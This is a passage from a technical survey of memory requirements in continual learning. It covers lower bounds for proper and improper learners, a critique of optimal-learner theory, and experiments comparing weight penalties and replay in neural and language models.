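| 8 | 10 |
| 16 | 3.2 |

The saving comes from boosting, which combines several mediocre hypotheses into an accurate one. A single hypothesis trained on a mixture of all tasks needs an error below ε/T on the mixture, because all its errors might fall in the same task. That takes a training set of order T·v/ε examples. The algorithm gets by with much smaller sets:

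1. During the first pass, collect a small training set from the mixture. As each task goes by, replace some of the stored examples at random with new ones, so that every task ends up with its share.
2. Fit a hypothesis to the set. Keep the hypothesis and delete the examples.
3. During each later pass, collect a new set in which points that the earlier hypotheses got wrong are more likely to appear, and fit another hypothesis to it. The learner doesn't need to store a weight for each point, because it can work out the weight from the stored hypotheses whenever it meets the point.
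4. Return the majority vote of the c hypotheses.

With four passes, each hypothesis can be wrong on about 1 in 566 of its reweighted points, whereas a single hypothesis could make only 1 error in 10,000. The algorithm also ignores a small share of the points with the largest weights, because including them would require far more examples.

The terms left out of the table eventually matter, because one of them grows as c⁴. For v = 1,000, with all unknown constants set to 1, the full formula falls to a minimum of roughly 170 times v·b at about eight passes, then rises with further passes.

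This method requires fresh examples from every old task, chosen using hypotheses that didn't exist when the learner first trained on that task. A small replay buffer can't supply these examples. A robot that keeps returning to the same buildings could collect them, and a company could draw them from an archive on slow disks. A learner that must permanently delete its data can't use the method.

### Why proper learners save less

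A majority vote usually lies outside the hypothesis class, so a proper learner can't return it. Chen and colleagues prove that, for some classes, any proper learner that makes c passes needs memory of order T·v·b/(c³ε), again ignoring logarithms. Extra passes can therefore reduce the memory needed by at most a factor of about c³.

The proof uses a problem called pointer chasing. Alice and Bob each hold a long list, and every entry gives a position in the other's list. They start at Alice's first entry, follow it to Bob's list, follow that entry back to Alice's, and continue for 2c + 1 steps. If they can exchange enough messages, each message needs to contain only one position. Running a learner for c passes gives them too few messages to do this, so they must send at least on the order of 1/c of a whole list in total.

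Chen and colleagues design a class in which any hypothesis that does well on all the tasks reveals this chain of positions. A proper learner has to return such a hypothesis, so it would solve the pointer problem, whereas an improper learner can label the points correctly without working out the chain.

The proven gap between the boosting algorithm and proper learners appears only when T/ε is very large. To reduce memory to about the size of one hypothesis, the boosting algorithm needs 4 ln(T/ε) passes, while a proper learner needs at least about (T/ε)^(1/3). For T/ε = 10⁹, these are 83 and 1,000 passes. With 100 tasks and a permitted error of 1 per cent, T/ε is 10,000 and the figures are 37 and 22, so the theorem does not rule out a proper learner that does just as well.

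### Optimal learners and perfect memory

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, allow any test of whether a weight vector is good enough for a task, such as an error below some threshold. The weights that pass the test form the task's acceptable set. A learner is *optimal* if its weights, after each task, are acceptable for every task so far, and if it responds in the same way to any two tasks with the same acceptable set.

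If every possible task depends only on the sum of two weights, the weight vectors (1, 3) and (2, 2) are interchangeable. Knoblauch and colleagues call a group of interchangeable vectors an *equivalence set*. A learner has *perfect memory* if, for every equivalence set that is still acceptable for all the old tasks, it can reconstruct at least one member from the state it carries. That state may take far less space than the data.

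Their main theorem is that an optimal learner generally has perfect memory. Suppose the learner forgets one equivalence set that suits all the old tasks. Later tasks may rule out every other candidate, leaving the learner unable to find the weights it needs. *The Ideal Continual Learner* makes nearly the same argument about the set of weights that minimise every old loss.

The idea is sound, but the formal version needs two repairs. The definition requires success on every sequence of tasks, including those that no weight vector can solve, so it makes sense only for solvable sequences. The definition of equivalence sets also fails when one acceptable set lies inside another. If there are only two possible tasks, one solved by weights A or B and the other only by B, a learner can safely forget A. The theorem therefore requires future tasks that can single out each candidate, as they can in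 Knoblauch and colleagues' linear example.

The theorem also doesn't specify how large a perfect memory must be. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting bound as order v·b, about the size of one hypothesis, and say it applies only to proper learners.

### Is optimal continual learning NP-hard?

Knoblauch and colleagues argue that an optimal learner has to determine whether acceptable sets overlap, and that this is NP-hard when the sets can be arbitrary polytopes (shapes with flat faces). Their example is a linear model whose predictions must all be within a fixed tolerance of the labels. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

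The example is in fact easy to solve. Each data point puts two linear inequalities on the weights. Joining the lists of inequalities is enough to intersect the polytopes they define, as the reference entry *Is there any efficient algorithm to compute the intersection of two (or k) polytopes* explains. Finding weights that satisfy the joint list is a linear programme, which fast algorithms can solve. Knoblauch and colleagues support their hardness claim by citing *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes* (Tiwary, 2008), which concerns a different problem. Its abstract describes a proof that computing all the corners or faces of an intersection is NP-hard when one polytope is given by its corners and the other by its faces, whereas a learner needs only one point in the intersection.

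Fitting a neural network to a single dataset is already NP-hard in the worst case. Continual learning with nonlinear models may well be NP-hard too, but that difficulty isn't specific to continual learning, and more memory wouldn't remove it.

### Does memorising beat regularising?

Knoblauch and colleagues' theorem requires that the learner can recover the acceptable weights from its carried state, but the state can take any form. In linear regression, for example, the full covariance matrix is enough, without any stored examples. The theorem therefore doesn't support their conclusion that methods that store examples should do better than penalty methods. The benchmark results they cite do agree with that conclusion.

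In the paper's own example, however, storing a sample of the data works less well than storing a description of the acceptable estimates. The learner estimates a two-dimensional mean, and an estimate is acceptable for a task if its average squared distance from the data is below a threshold. The acceptable estimates form a disc around the task's mean. Three numbers describe the disc, two for its centre and one for its radius, so a learner that stores them for each task has perfect memory. A sample of the data would give it only an approximate disc.

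In practice, small buffers and approximate penalties are both imperfect memories, and the theorem gives no way to compare them. Replay often outperforms penalties in neural networks, but the small size of the examples and the network's changing curvature explain this better than the theorem does.

### Why linear regression escapes

In linear regression, a learner that stores w₁ and a running sum of covariance matrices can reproduce joint training on any number of tasks, T, with memory that doesn't depend on T. Chen and colleagues, however, prove that memory must grow in proportion to T. Both results are correct, so they must rest on different assumptions.

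Linear models differ from the hard classes because their squared error has the same curvature at all weights, so the errors of any number of tasks add up to one quadratic function with a single d × d matrix. The shared optimum doesn't explain the difference, because one perfect hypothesis fits all the tasks in the hard classes too. Alice's secret numbers can't be combined into something shorter, because each is a separate fact that a later task may require.

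The shared optimum has a different role. It ensures that the weights with the lowest total error are also good for each individual task.

The memory required also depends on how we score the learner. In an example from Knoblauch and colleagues, a linear model has two weights, and every prediction must be within a fixed tolerance. Each data point then confines the weights to a strip between two parallel lines. After many tasks, the acceptable weights form a polygon, and each new task can cut off another corner. A polygon with 200 sides takes about 400 numbers to describe, and the learner has to remember every corner because a later task may accept only weights close to one of them. The memory needed to avoid forgetting therefore grows with the number of tasks, even with two weights. If the score is total squared error instead, it is always enough to store the two weights and the three distinct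 entries of a symmetric matrix.

### The floor for linear regression

*Space lower bounds for linear prediction in the streaming model* (Dagan, Kur and Shamir, 2019) proves that a linear regression learner that sees each of d examples only once needs memory of order d² bits to bring its total squared error below a certain constant. This holds even if the labels have no noise and some weight vector fits every example exactly.

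The core of their proof resembles the two-task protocol. One party holds a random subspace of dimension d/2, the other holds one of dimension d/2 − 1, and they must find a vector nearly orthogonal to both after a single message from the first party to the second. The number of clearly different subspaces the first party could hold is exponential in d², so by the counting argument at the start of this section, the message needs order d² bits, whatever penalty, sketch or buffer a method uses.

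A method from *The Ideal Continual Learner* comes close to this lower bound. For noiseless linear tasks with a common solution, the learner keeps one solution and a basis for the directions that no task has used. Each new task shrinks the basis or leaves it unchanged, so storage never grows. A learner with 200 weights stores 20,200 numbers after 100 independent examples, 10,200 after 150, and only the 200 weights after 200, when the solution is unique.

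The d² lower bound applies when the first task relies about equally on half of all directions. If a few directions account for most of the curvature, storing kd numbers can be enough, as in the earlier power-law examples. It is therefore worth measuring the eigenvalues before ruling out a small memory.

### When more data can replace memory

Within a single task, a learner can sometimes compensate for a small memory with more examples. Sharan, Sidford and Valiant (2019), in *Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Linear Regression with Small Error*, study a stream of examples from one linear problem with d unknown weights. A learner with on the order of d² log(1/ε) bits of memory can find the weights to within a distance ε from d examples. A learner with at most d²/4 bits needs at least on the order of d·log log(1/ε) examples when ε is very small. Since log log(1/ε) grows very slowly as ε shrinks (it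 is about 2.6 at ε = 10⁻⁶), the proven increase in examples is modest.

For some classification problems the proven trade-off is much steeper. Suppose examples take b bits and the best hypothesis takes u bits. Brown, Bun and Smith (2022), in *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models*, prove that a learner that sees n examples once needs about b·u²/n bits, up to logarithmic factors. They conjectured a similar bound for several passes, and Li, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Multi-Pass Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Problems*, proved it. With c passes over the same n examples, the requirement becomes

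b·u²/(n·c) bits.

If b, u and n are all 1,000, one pass needs about a million bits of memory. Making ten passes lowers the bound to 100,000 bits, and so does using ten times as many fresh examples. Repeating old examples therefore lowers this bound no more than collecting new ones would.

A learner can use extra data and passes to make up for limited memory only while the task's data is still available. In the bound of Chen and colleagues, the learner has unlimited examples of each task, but they don't help once the task is over. A learner short of memory should therefore use any extra data and passes before it deletes the task's data, because examples of the next task can't replace what it failed to keep.

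### Checking whether a budget is hopeless

More memory does not help if no single model can do all the tasks. *Effect of Spherical Parameter Space on Number of Non-Forgetting Tasks and Capacity* (Mirhosseini, 2026) studies this limit for weights on a sphere with very many dimensions. Weights solve a task if they lie within a certain angle of its optimum, and this angle shrinks as curvature rises. The optima of unrelated tasks are nearly at right angles on such a sphere, so T unrelated tasks can share a solution only if the angle for each task is at least arccos(1/√T), which is 45 degrees for two tasks, 60 for four and 84 for a hundred. Related tasks, which Mirhosseini models as clusters, have optima closer together and can share a solution more easily. The analysis overstates the difficulty for neural networks because it assumes equal curvature in every direction, whereas many directions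 in a real network are nearly flat.

For a particular problem, three checks are more useful than the general theorems:

1. Train one model jointly on a few pilot tasks. If it does badly on some of them, try a larger model or separate models before buying more memory.
2. Count the bits of unrelated information that the final test requires and later tasks won't supply again. Compare the total with the whole carried state, including the weights. A network with a million 32-bit weights holds at most 32 million bits. If 1,000 tasks each contain 100,000 bits of unrelated facts, the total is 100 million bits, and no training method can fit them into that network.
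3. Find out whether the learner can return to old tasks. If it can, neither the bit count nor the single-pass bound limits what it must carry between visits, although the final model still has to hold everything the test requires.

A budget that passes these checks may still be too small. The bit count includes only clearly unrelated information, so it is usually well below what a practical method needs.

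## Measuring whether a memory budget works on a neural network

In linear regression, we can calculate how much error a given memory will leave. For a neural network we have to measure it, because the stored curvature describes the old task's loss only near the old weights. The features the network computes from its inputs also change during training, and there may be no single set of weights that suits every task.

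### How a quadratic penalty misjudges a large move

A network with two layers that each multiply their input by the same weight w predicts w² for an input of 1. Suppose task 1 consists of only this input, with label 1, and training ends at w₁ = 1. The error on task 1 is (w² − 1)². The prediction's gradient at w₁ is 2, so the quadratic penalty for moving to w is 4(w − 1)².

| New weight | True error on task 1 | Quadratic penalty |
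|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.044 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | 0 | 16 |

The penalty is close to the true error for the small move, but less than half of it at w = 2 and four times as large at w = 0. At w = −1 the network makes the same prediction as before, yet the penalty is the largest in the table. If the error on task 2 is (w + 1)², w = −1 solves both tasks, but the penalised learner stops at w = 0.6, with an error of 0.41 on task 1 and 2.56 on task 2.

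A more accurate importance matrix would change nothing here, since 4 is already the exact value at w₁. Rescaling the penalty wouldn't help either, because the right multiplier depends on the weight's final value. It is 2.25 at w = 2, 0.25 at w = 0 and zero at w = −1.

The same limit applies to language models. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) show that a penalty on changes in a model's predictions becomes a quadratic Fisher penalty when the weight changes are small. In *Replay on Demand*, Lukas Thede and colleagues derive a similar result for replay, which also requires the old weights to minimise the loss on the replayed text. If the model replays text from another source instead, the gradient at the old weights isn't zero, so the model can lower its replay loss by learning the substitute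 text without staying any closer to its old behaviour.

### Moving features and full networks

Linear theory fits a network best when the network is so wide that its features hardly change during training. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, prove that in this regime plain gradient descent can make forgetting as small as we like without storing any old data. The tasks must have class centres at right angles to one another, and training needs enough examples, a wide enough network and early stopping. The width they prove sufficient grows with the eighth power of the number of inputs and the fourth power of the number of tasks. For ten inputs and two tasks, that is 1.6 billion hidden units if we ignore constants, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary networks.

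They also find that a penalty doesn't reduce forgetting in this regime, because it only rescales the step size. This is probably because they use the hinge loss, whose slope doesn't depend on the size of the error. With squared error, as earlier sections showed, a penalty changes how strongly the learner holds each weight to its old value.

A pilot run can show how far an ordinary network is from this regime. After training on task 2, the experimenter recomputes the squared gradients on task 1's examples at the new weights and compares them with the stored ones. In the one-weight network, the squared gradient rises from 4 to 16 when w moves from 1 to 2. A change this large is a reason to store examples instead of a better approximation of the old curvature.

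Some networks are too full to learn another task without forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Martin Marek and colleagues trained a model with six million weights on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. They cite estimates that such models can store two to four bits per weight, which is at most three megabytes for this model. Even when trained on English and Spanish together, it couldn't reach a low loss on both. When they fine-tuned it on Spanish, with a penalty for changing its predictions on old text, every improvement in Spanish made its English worse. A model of the same size that had seen only 20 tokens per weight improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. Carrying more memory between tasks can change the balance a full model strikes between old and new tasks, but it can't remove the trade-off.

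### A test procedure

The test needs a pilot sequence of tasks whose data the experimenter is allowed to keep, so that held-out examples from every old task are available at the end. The experimenter then plots the final error against the number of bytes the learner carries between tasks.

1. Train two baselines: one model on all tasks jointly, and one on the tasks in sequence with no added memory. Express each result as the share of the gap between them that the method closes. Without the joint baseline, a curve that levels off is ambiguous, because either the memory is large enough or the network is full. If a method's curve clearly beats the joint baseline, the joint model probably needs more training or better tuning.

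2. Sweep the memory size from zero to all the old data, roughly doubling it each time. Methods that work well with a small memory are often not the best with a large one, in which case their curves cross. An experiment at a single size can't reveal this.

3. Retune the penalty strength, or the share of old examples in each batch, at every memory size. If the settings come from another size, the curve may flatten or turn upwards as memory grows.

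4. Compare methods at equal bytes, including the stored weights. A weight usually takes four bytes and a pixel value one, so the network with a million weights takes up as much space as about 1,300 small colour images, not the 325 that counting numbers gave. Between tasks, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) carries the weights and a diagonal, so the fair comparison is a replay learner with the weights and 1,300 images. During training, EWC also needs a fixed copy of the old weights, which is why *CLoG* (2024), a benchmark for image generators, counts its memory as three times the model size. Leaving out these costs shifts a method's whole curve to the left, so that it appears to do well with almost no memory.

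5. Report forgetting and new-task error separately. If only their sum appears in the plot, a flat curve can hide a fall in one and an equal rise in the other.

6. Repeat the test with several task orders and random seeds. A dip or crossing that moves when the order changes comes from the order, not from the memory size. If the spread between orders is wider than the gap between two methods, the test hasn't separated them.

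### Weight penalties on pre-trained models

Fine-tuning a large pre-trained network often changes its weights only through a low-rank adapter. For each weight matrix W, the learner trains two thin matrices A and B and uses W + AB. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Yaoyue Zheng and colleagues, ICLR 2026) combines EWC with such an adapter. After each task, the learner adds AB to the weights and starts a fresh adapter, so the memory doesn't grow with the number of tasks. A diagonal Fisher matrix, accumulated over the tasks, penalises changes in the entries of AB. Penalising A and B separately lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 87.9 to 86.4 per cent, because each weight change depends on both matrices.

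The table gives average accuracy after the last task, in per cent. DomainNet has five tasks and the others have ten.

| Test | Adapter, no penalty | Adapter with EWC | Joint training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0 | 87.9 | 92.8 | 50% |
| DomainNet | 69.8 | 73.5 | 76.8 | 52% |
| ImageNet-R | 64.9 | 72.9 | 81.7 | 48% |
| ImageNet-A | 40.0 | 59.9 | 65.0 | 80% |

A diagonal penalty therefore closes about half the gap on three of the tests and most of it on the fourth, with the same penalty strength on all four. But the best strength depends on how the learner estimates the Fisher matrix. It was 100 times smaller with the exact version than with the empirical one.

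Training with the penalty took about 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 18 without it. InfLoRA and SD-LoRA, which keep separate adapters for each task, took 20 and 37. The penalty added only nine seconds to the ten minutes that each CIFAR-100 task took. Training takes much more memory than the state carried between tasks. The image network has about 86 million weights, so the weights and a full diagonal together take about 0.7 gigabytes.

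The results also show why forgetting and new-task error should be scored separately. On ImageNet-A, InfLoRA and SD-LoRA would get about the same forgetting score, because both retained about 88.6 per cent of their best accuracy on old tasks. But just after learning each task, InfLoRA reached only 73 per cent of the accuracy of a model trained on that task alone, while SD-LoRA reached 92 per cent.

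In a text classification test on a Llama model with about a billion weights, task order mattered as much as the choice of method. Across three orders, EWC reached 61.2, 60.5 and 67.6 per cent. O-LoRA, which keeps the adapters for different tasks orthogonal, reached 57.0, 55.7 and 67.3 per cent. EWC led by more than four points in two orders and by 0.3 in the third.

Zheng and colleagues note that the Fisher estimate becomes less accurate as the sequence grows. They also found that EWC was less able to learn new tasks on ImageNet-R, whose images come in many artistic styles. CL-LoRA, another adapter method, reached 78.7 per cent on ImageNet-R, almost six points more than EWC.

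### Is GPU time the real limit?

In *Forget Forgetting*, Dongkyu Cho and colleagues use cloud prices to support their claim that GPU time costs more than storage. Renting a machine with eight A100 GPUs can cost more than 30 dollars an hour, while storing a terabyte costs less than 25 dollars a month. All 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 take up only 154 megabytes.

The test used CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, and the network had to tell all the classes apart. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

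| Method | 20 images per class (4%) | 80 (16%) | 200 (40%) | 400 (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.6 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| WA | 61.3 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| FOSTER | 66.2 | 67.7 | 73.5 | 77.3 |
| Weight Space Consolidation | 52.2 | 66.9 | 74.5 | 77.7 |

WA corrects the network's bias towards recent classes. It beats plain replay by almost 13 points with the smallest buffer but loses to it with the largest. FOSTER doubles the size of the network and took four to five times as long to train as replay. The second copy of the network takes only about as much space as six more images per class, so it doesn't explain FOSTER's lead with the smallest buffer.

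Early in each task, Cho and colleagues' own method, Weight Space Consolidation, moves the weights that have contributed least to learning back towards their earlier values. It then averages the weights over the rest of training. It takes about as long as plain replay, which Cho and colleagues report is a third to a quarter of the time the leading alternatives need.

These results support choosing a simple method when the buffer is large, but buffer size still matters. Plain replay gained 12 points between 80 and 400 images per class and was still improving when the buffer held all the old data. However, when the buffer is large, old examples dominate training and accuracy on new tasks falls.

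The case is stronger on TRACE, a sequence of eight language tasks that includes meeting summaries, code and mathematics. As the first section described, a larger buffer there greatly increased training time without steadily improving scores. At every buffer size, Weight Space Consolidation scored 2 to 9 per cent higher than methods that train a model for each task and merge them afterwards. It needed GPU memory for two models, compared with eight for the merging methods. But Cho and colleagues tuned every method with a 20 per cent buffer and reused the settings at other sizes, so scores at those sizes might improve with retuning.

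### How much old text a language model needs

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.3 billion weights on twelve kinds of text. They conclude that forgetting stops when old text makes up 1 per cent of the training data. In one run, the model had seen about 600,000 old tokens by the time it performed best on the new text. At two bytes each, these take up 1.2 megabytes, far less than the smallest model.

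Their fitted formula gives a more cautious picture. It is

rise in loss on old text = A × (number of new tokens)^β / ((1 + Bp)d)^α + E,

where p is the share of old text, d is the number of weights, and the other letters are constants for each kind of text. By this formula, replaying 1 per cent removes 96 per cent of the first term when the new text is mathematics, but only about half when it is Wikipedia. The term E, about 0.05, remains whatever the share. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to restarting training at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with.

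The amount of old text stored matters, as well as its share of the training data. A very small amount was enough when there was little new data. When there was a lot, training lasted longer and the model trained on the same stored tokens so many times that it overfitted them, and its loss on other old text rose.

Larger training runs need a larger share of replay. Thede and colleagues trained a model with 12 billion weights on about 12 billion tokens, mostly legal text, varying the amount of replay.

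| Share of old text | Rise in loss on old text | Drop on general benchmarks (points) | Loss on legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.553 | 12.2 | 0.972 |
| 10% | 0.125 | 6.7 | 0.967 |
| 20% | 0.082 | 5.5 | 0.970 |
| 50% | 0.024 | 3.6 | 0.992 |

Replaying 10 per cent removed more than three quarters of the rise in loss but less than half of the drop on benchmarks. A learner that monitors only the loss would therefore stop adding old text too early. Each setting was run only once, so small differences in the table are weak evidence. The 10 per cent share is about 1.2 billion tokens, which take up about five gigabytes at four bytes each. The model takes up 24 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

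Whether a memory budget works also depends on how harsh the later training is. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, including 2 old examples in each batch of 32 prevented the damage when later training was gentle, but the same share only reduced it in the stress tests described earlier.

### When the old data is out of reach

All this suggests that memory limits matter less than they did. The old text a language model needs can take up much less space than its weights, and storage is cheap. Replay may also help with the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites Kotha and Liang's finding that replay made training up to 2.06 times as data-efficient. Developers with access to the old data already use replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with replay from its base model's public training data, along with examples the base model generated.

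But many learners never have the old data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) notes that the pretraining data of modern language models is rarely available. Riemer and colleagues give proprietary data, licences and privacy as reasons. A larger disk doesn't help a hospital that has to delete patient records. The limit can also be physical. A camera that records a gigabyte an hour and has 64 megabytes free can keep less than four minutes of footage. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not be feasible where data is private or arrives only as a stream.

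Riemer and colleagues tested ways to limit forgetting without the original pretraining data. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on 1,000 examples of a single task, using adapters less than half a per cent of the model's size. They replayed public web text instead, penalised changes in the model's predictions, or did both. The table gives averages over the models, in points.

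| Web texts per new example | Penalty strength | Drop on general benchmarks | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 0 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Web text alone removed about two thirds of the forgetting, and using seven times as much removed little more. The stronger penalty removed over 90 per cent without any old data, but it also reduced the gain on the new task by more than a quarter. It needs only the old model, which is already in memory under the adapter. The experiment covered one round of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how the penalty would perform over a long sequence of tasks.

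Evidence on replaying a model's own output is mixed. Marek and colleagues prompted a Llama model with a billion weights using only the start-of-text marker, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data. Penalising changed predictions on these passages almost eliminated forgetting while the model learned a hardware description language. Riemer and colleagues also tried generated examples but couldn't make them varied enough to help much. The results may differ because of how each team generated its examples, so the method should be tested before a learner depends on it.

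Stored directions remain an option for a longer sequence of tasks. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) describes a method that protects stored subspaces in a Llama model with a billion weights. By the last task of one sequence, the subspaces alone took up 1.42 gibibytes, and each training step took 25 to 33 per cent longer than in plain fine-tuning. The same amount of memory could hold about 380 million tokens of old text, if the learner were allowed to keep it.
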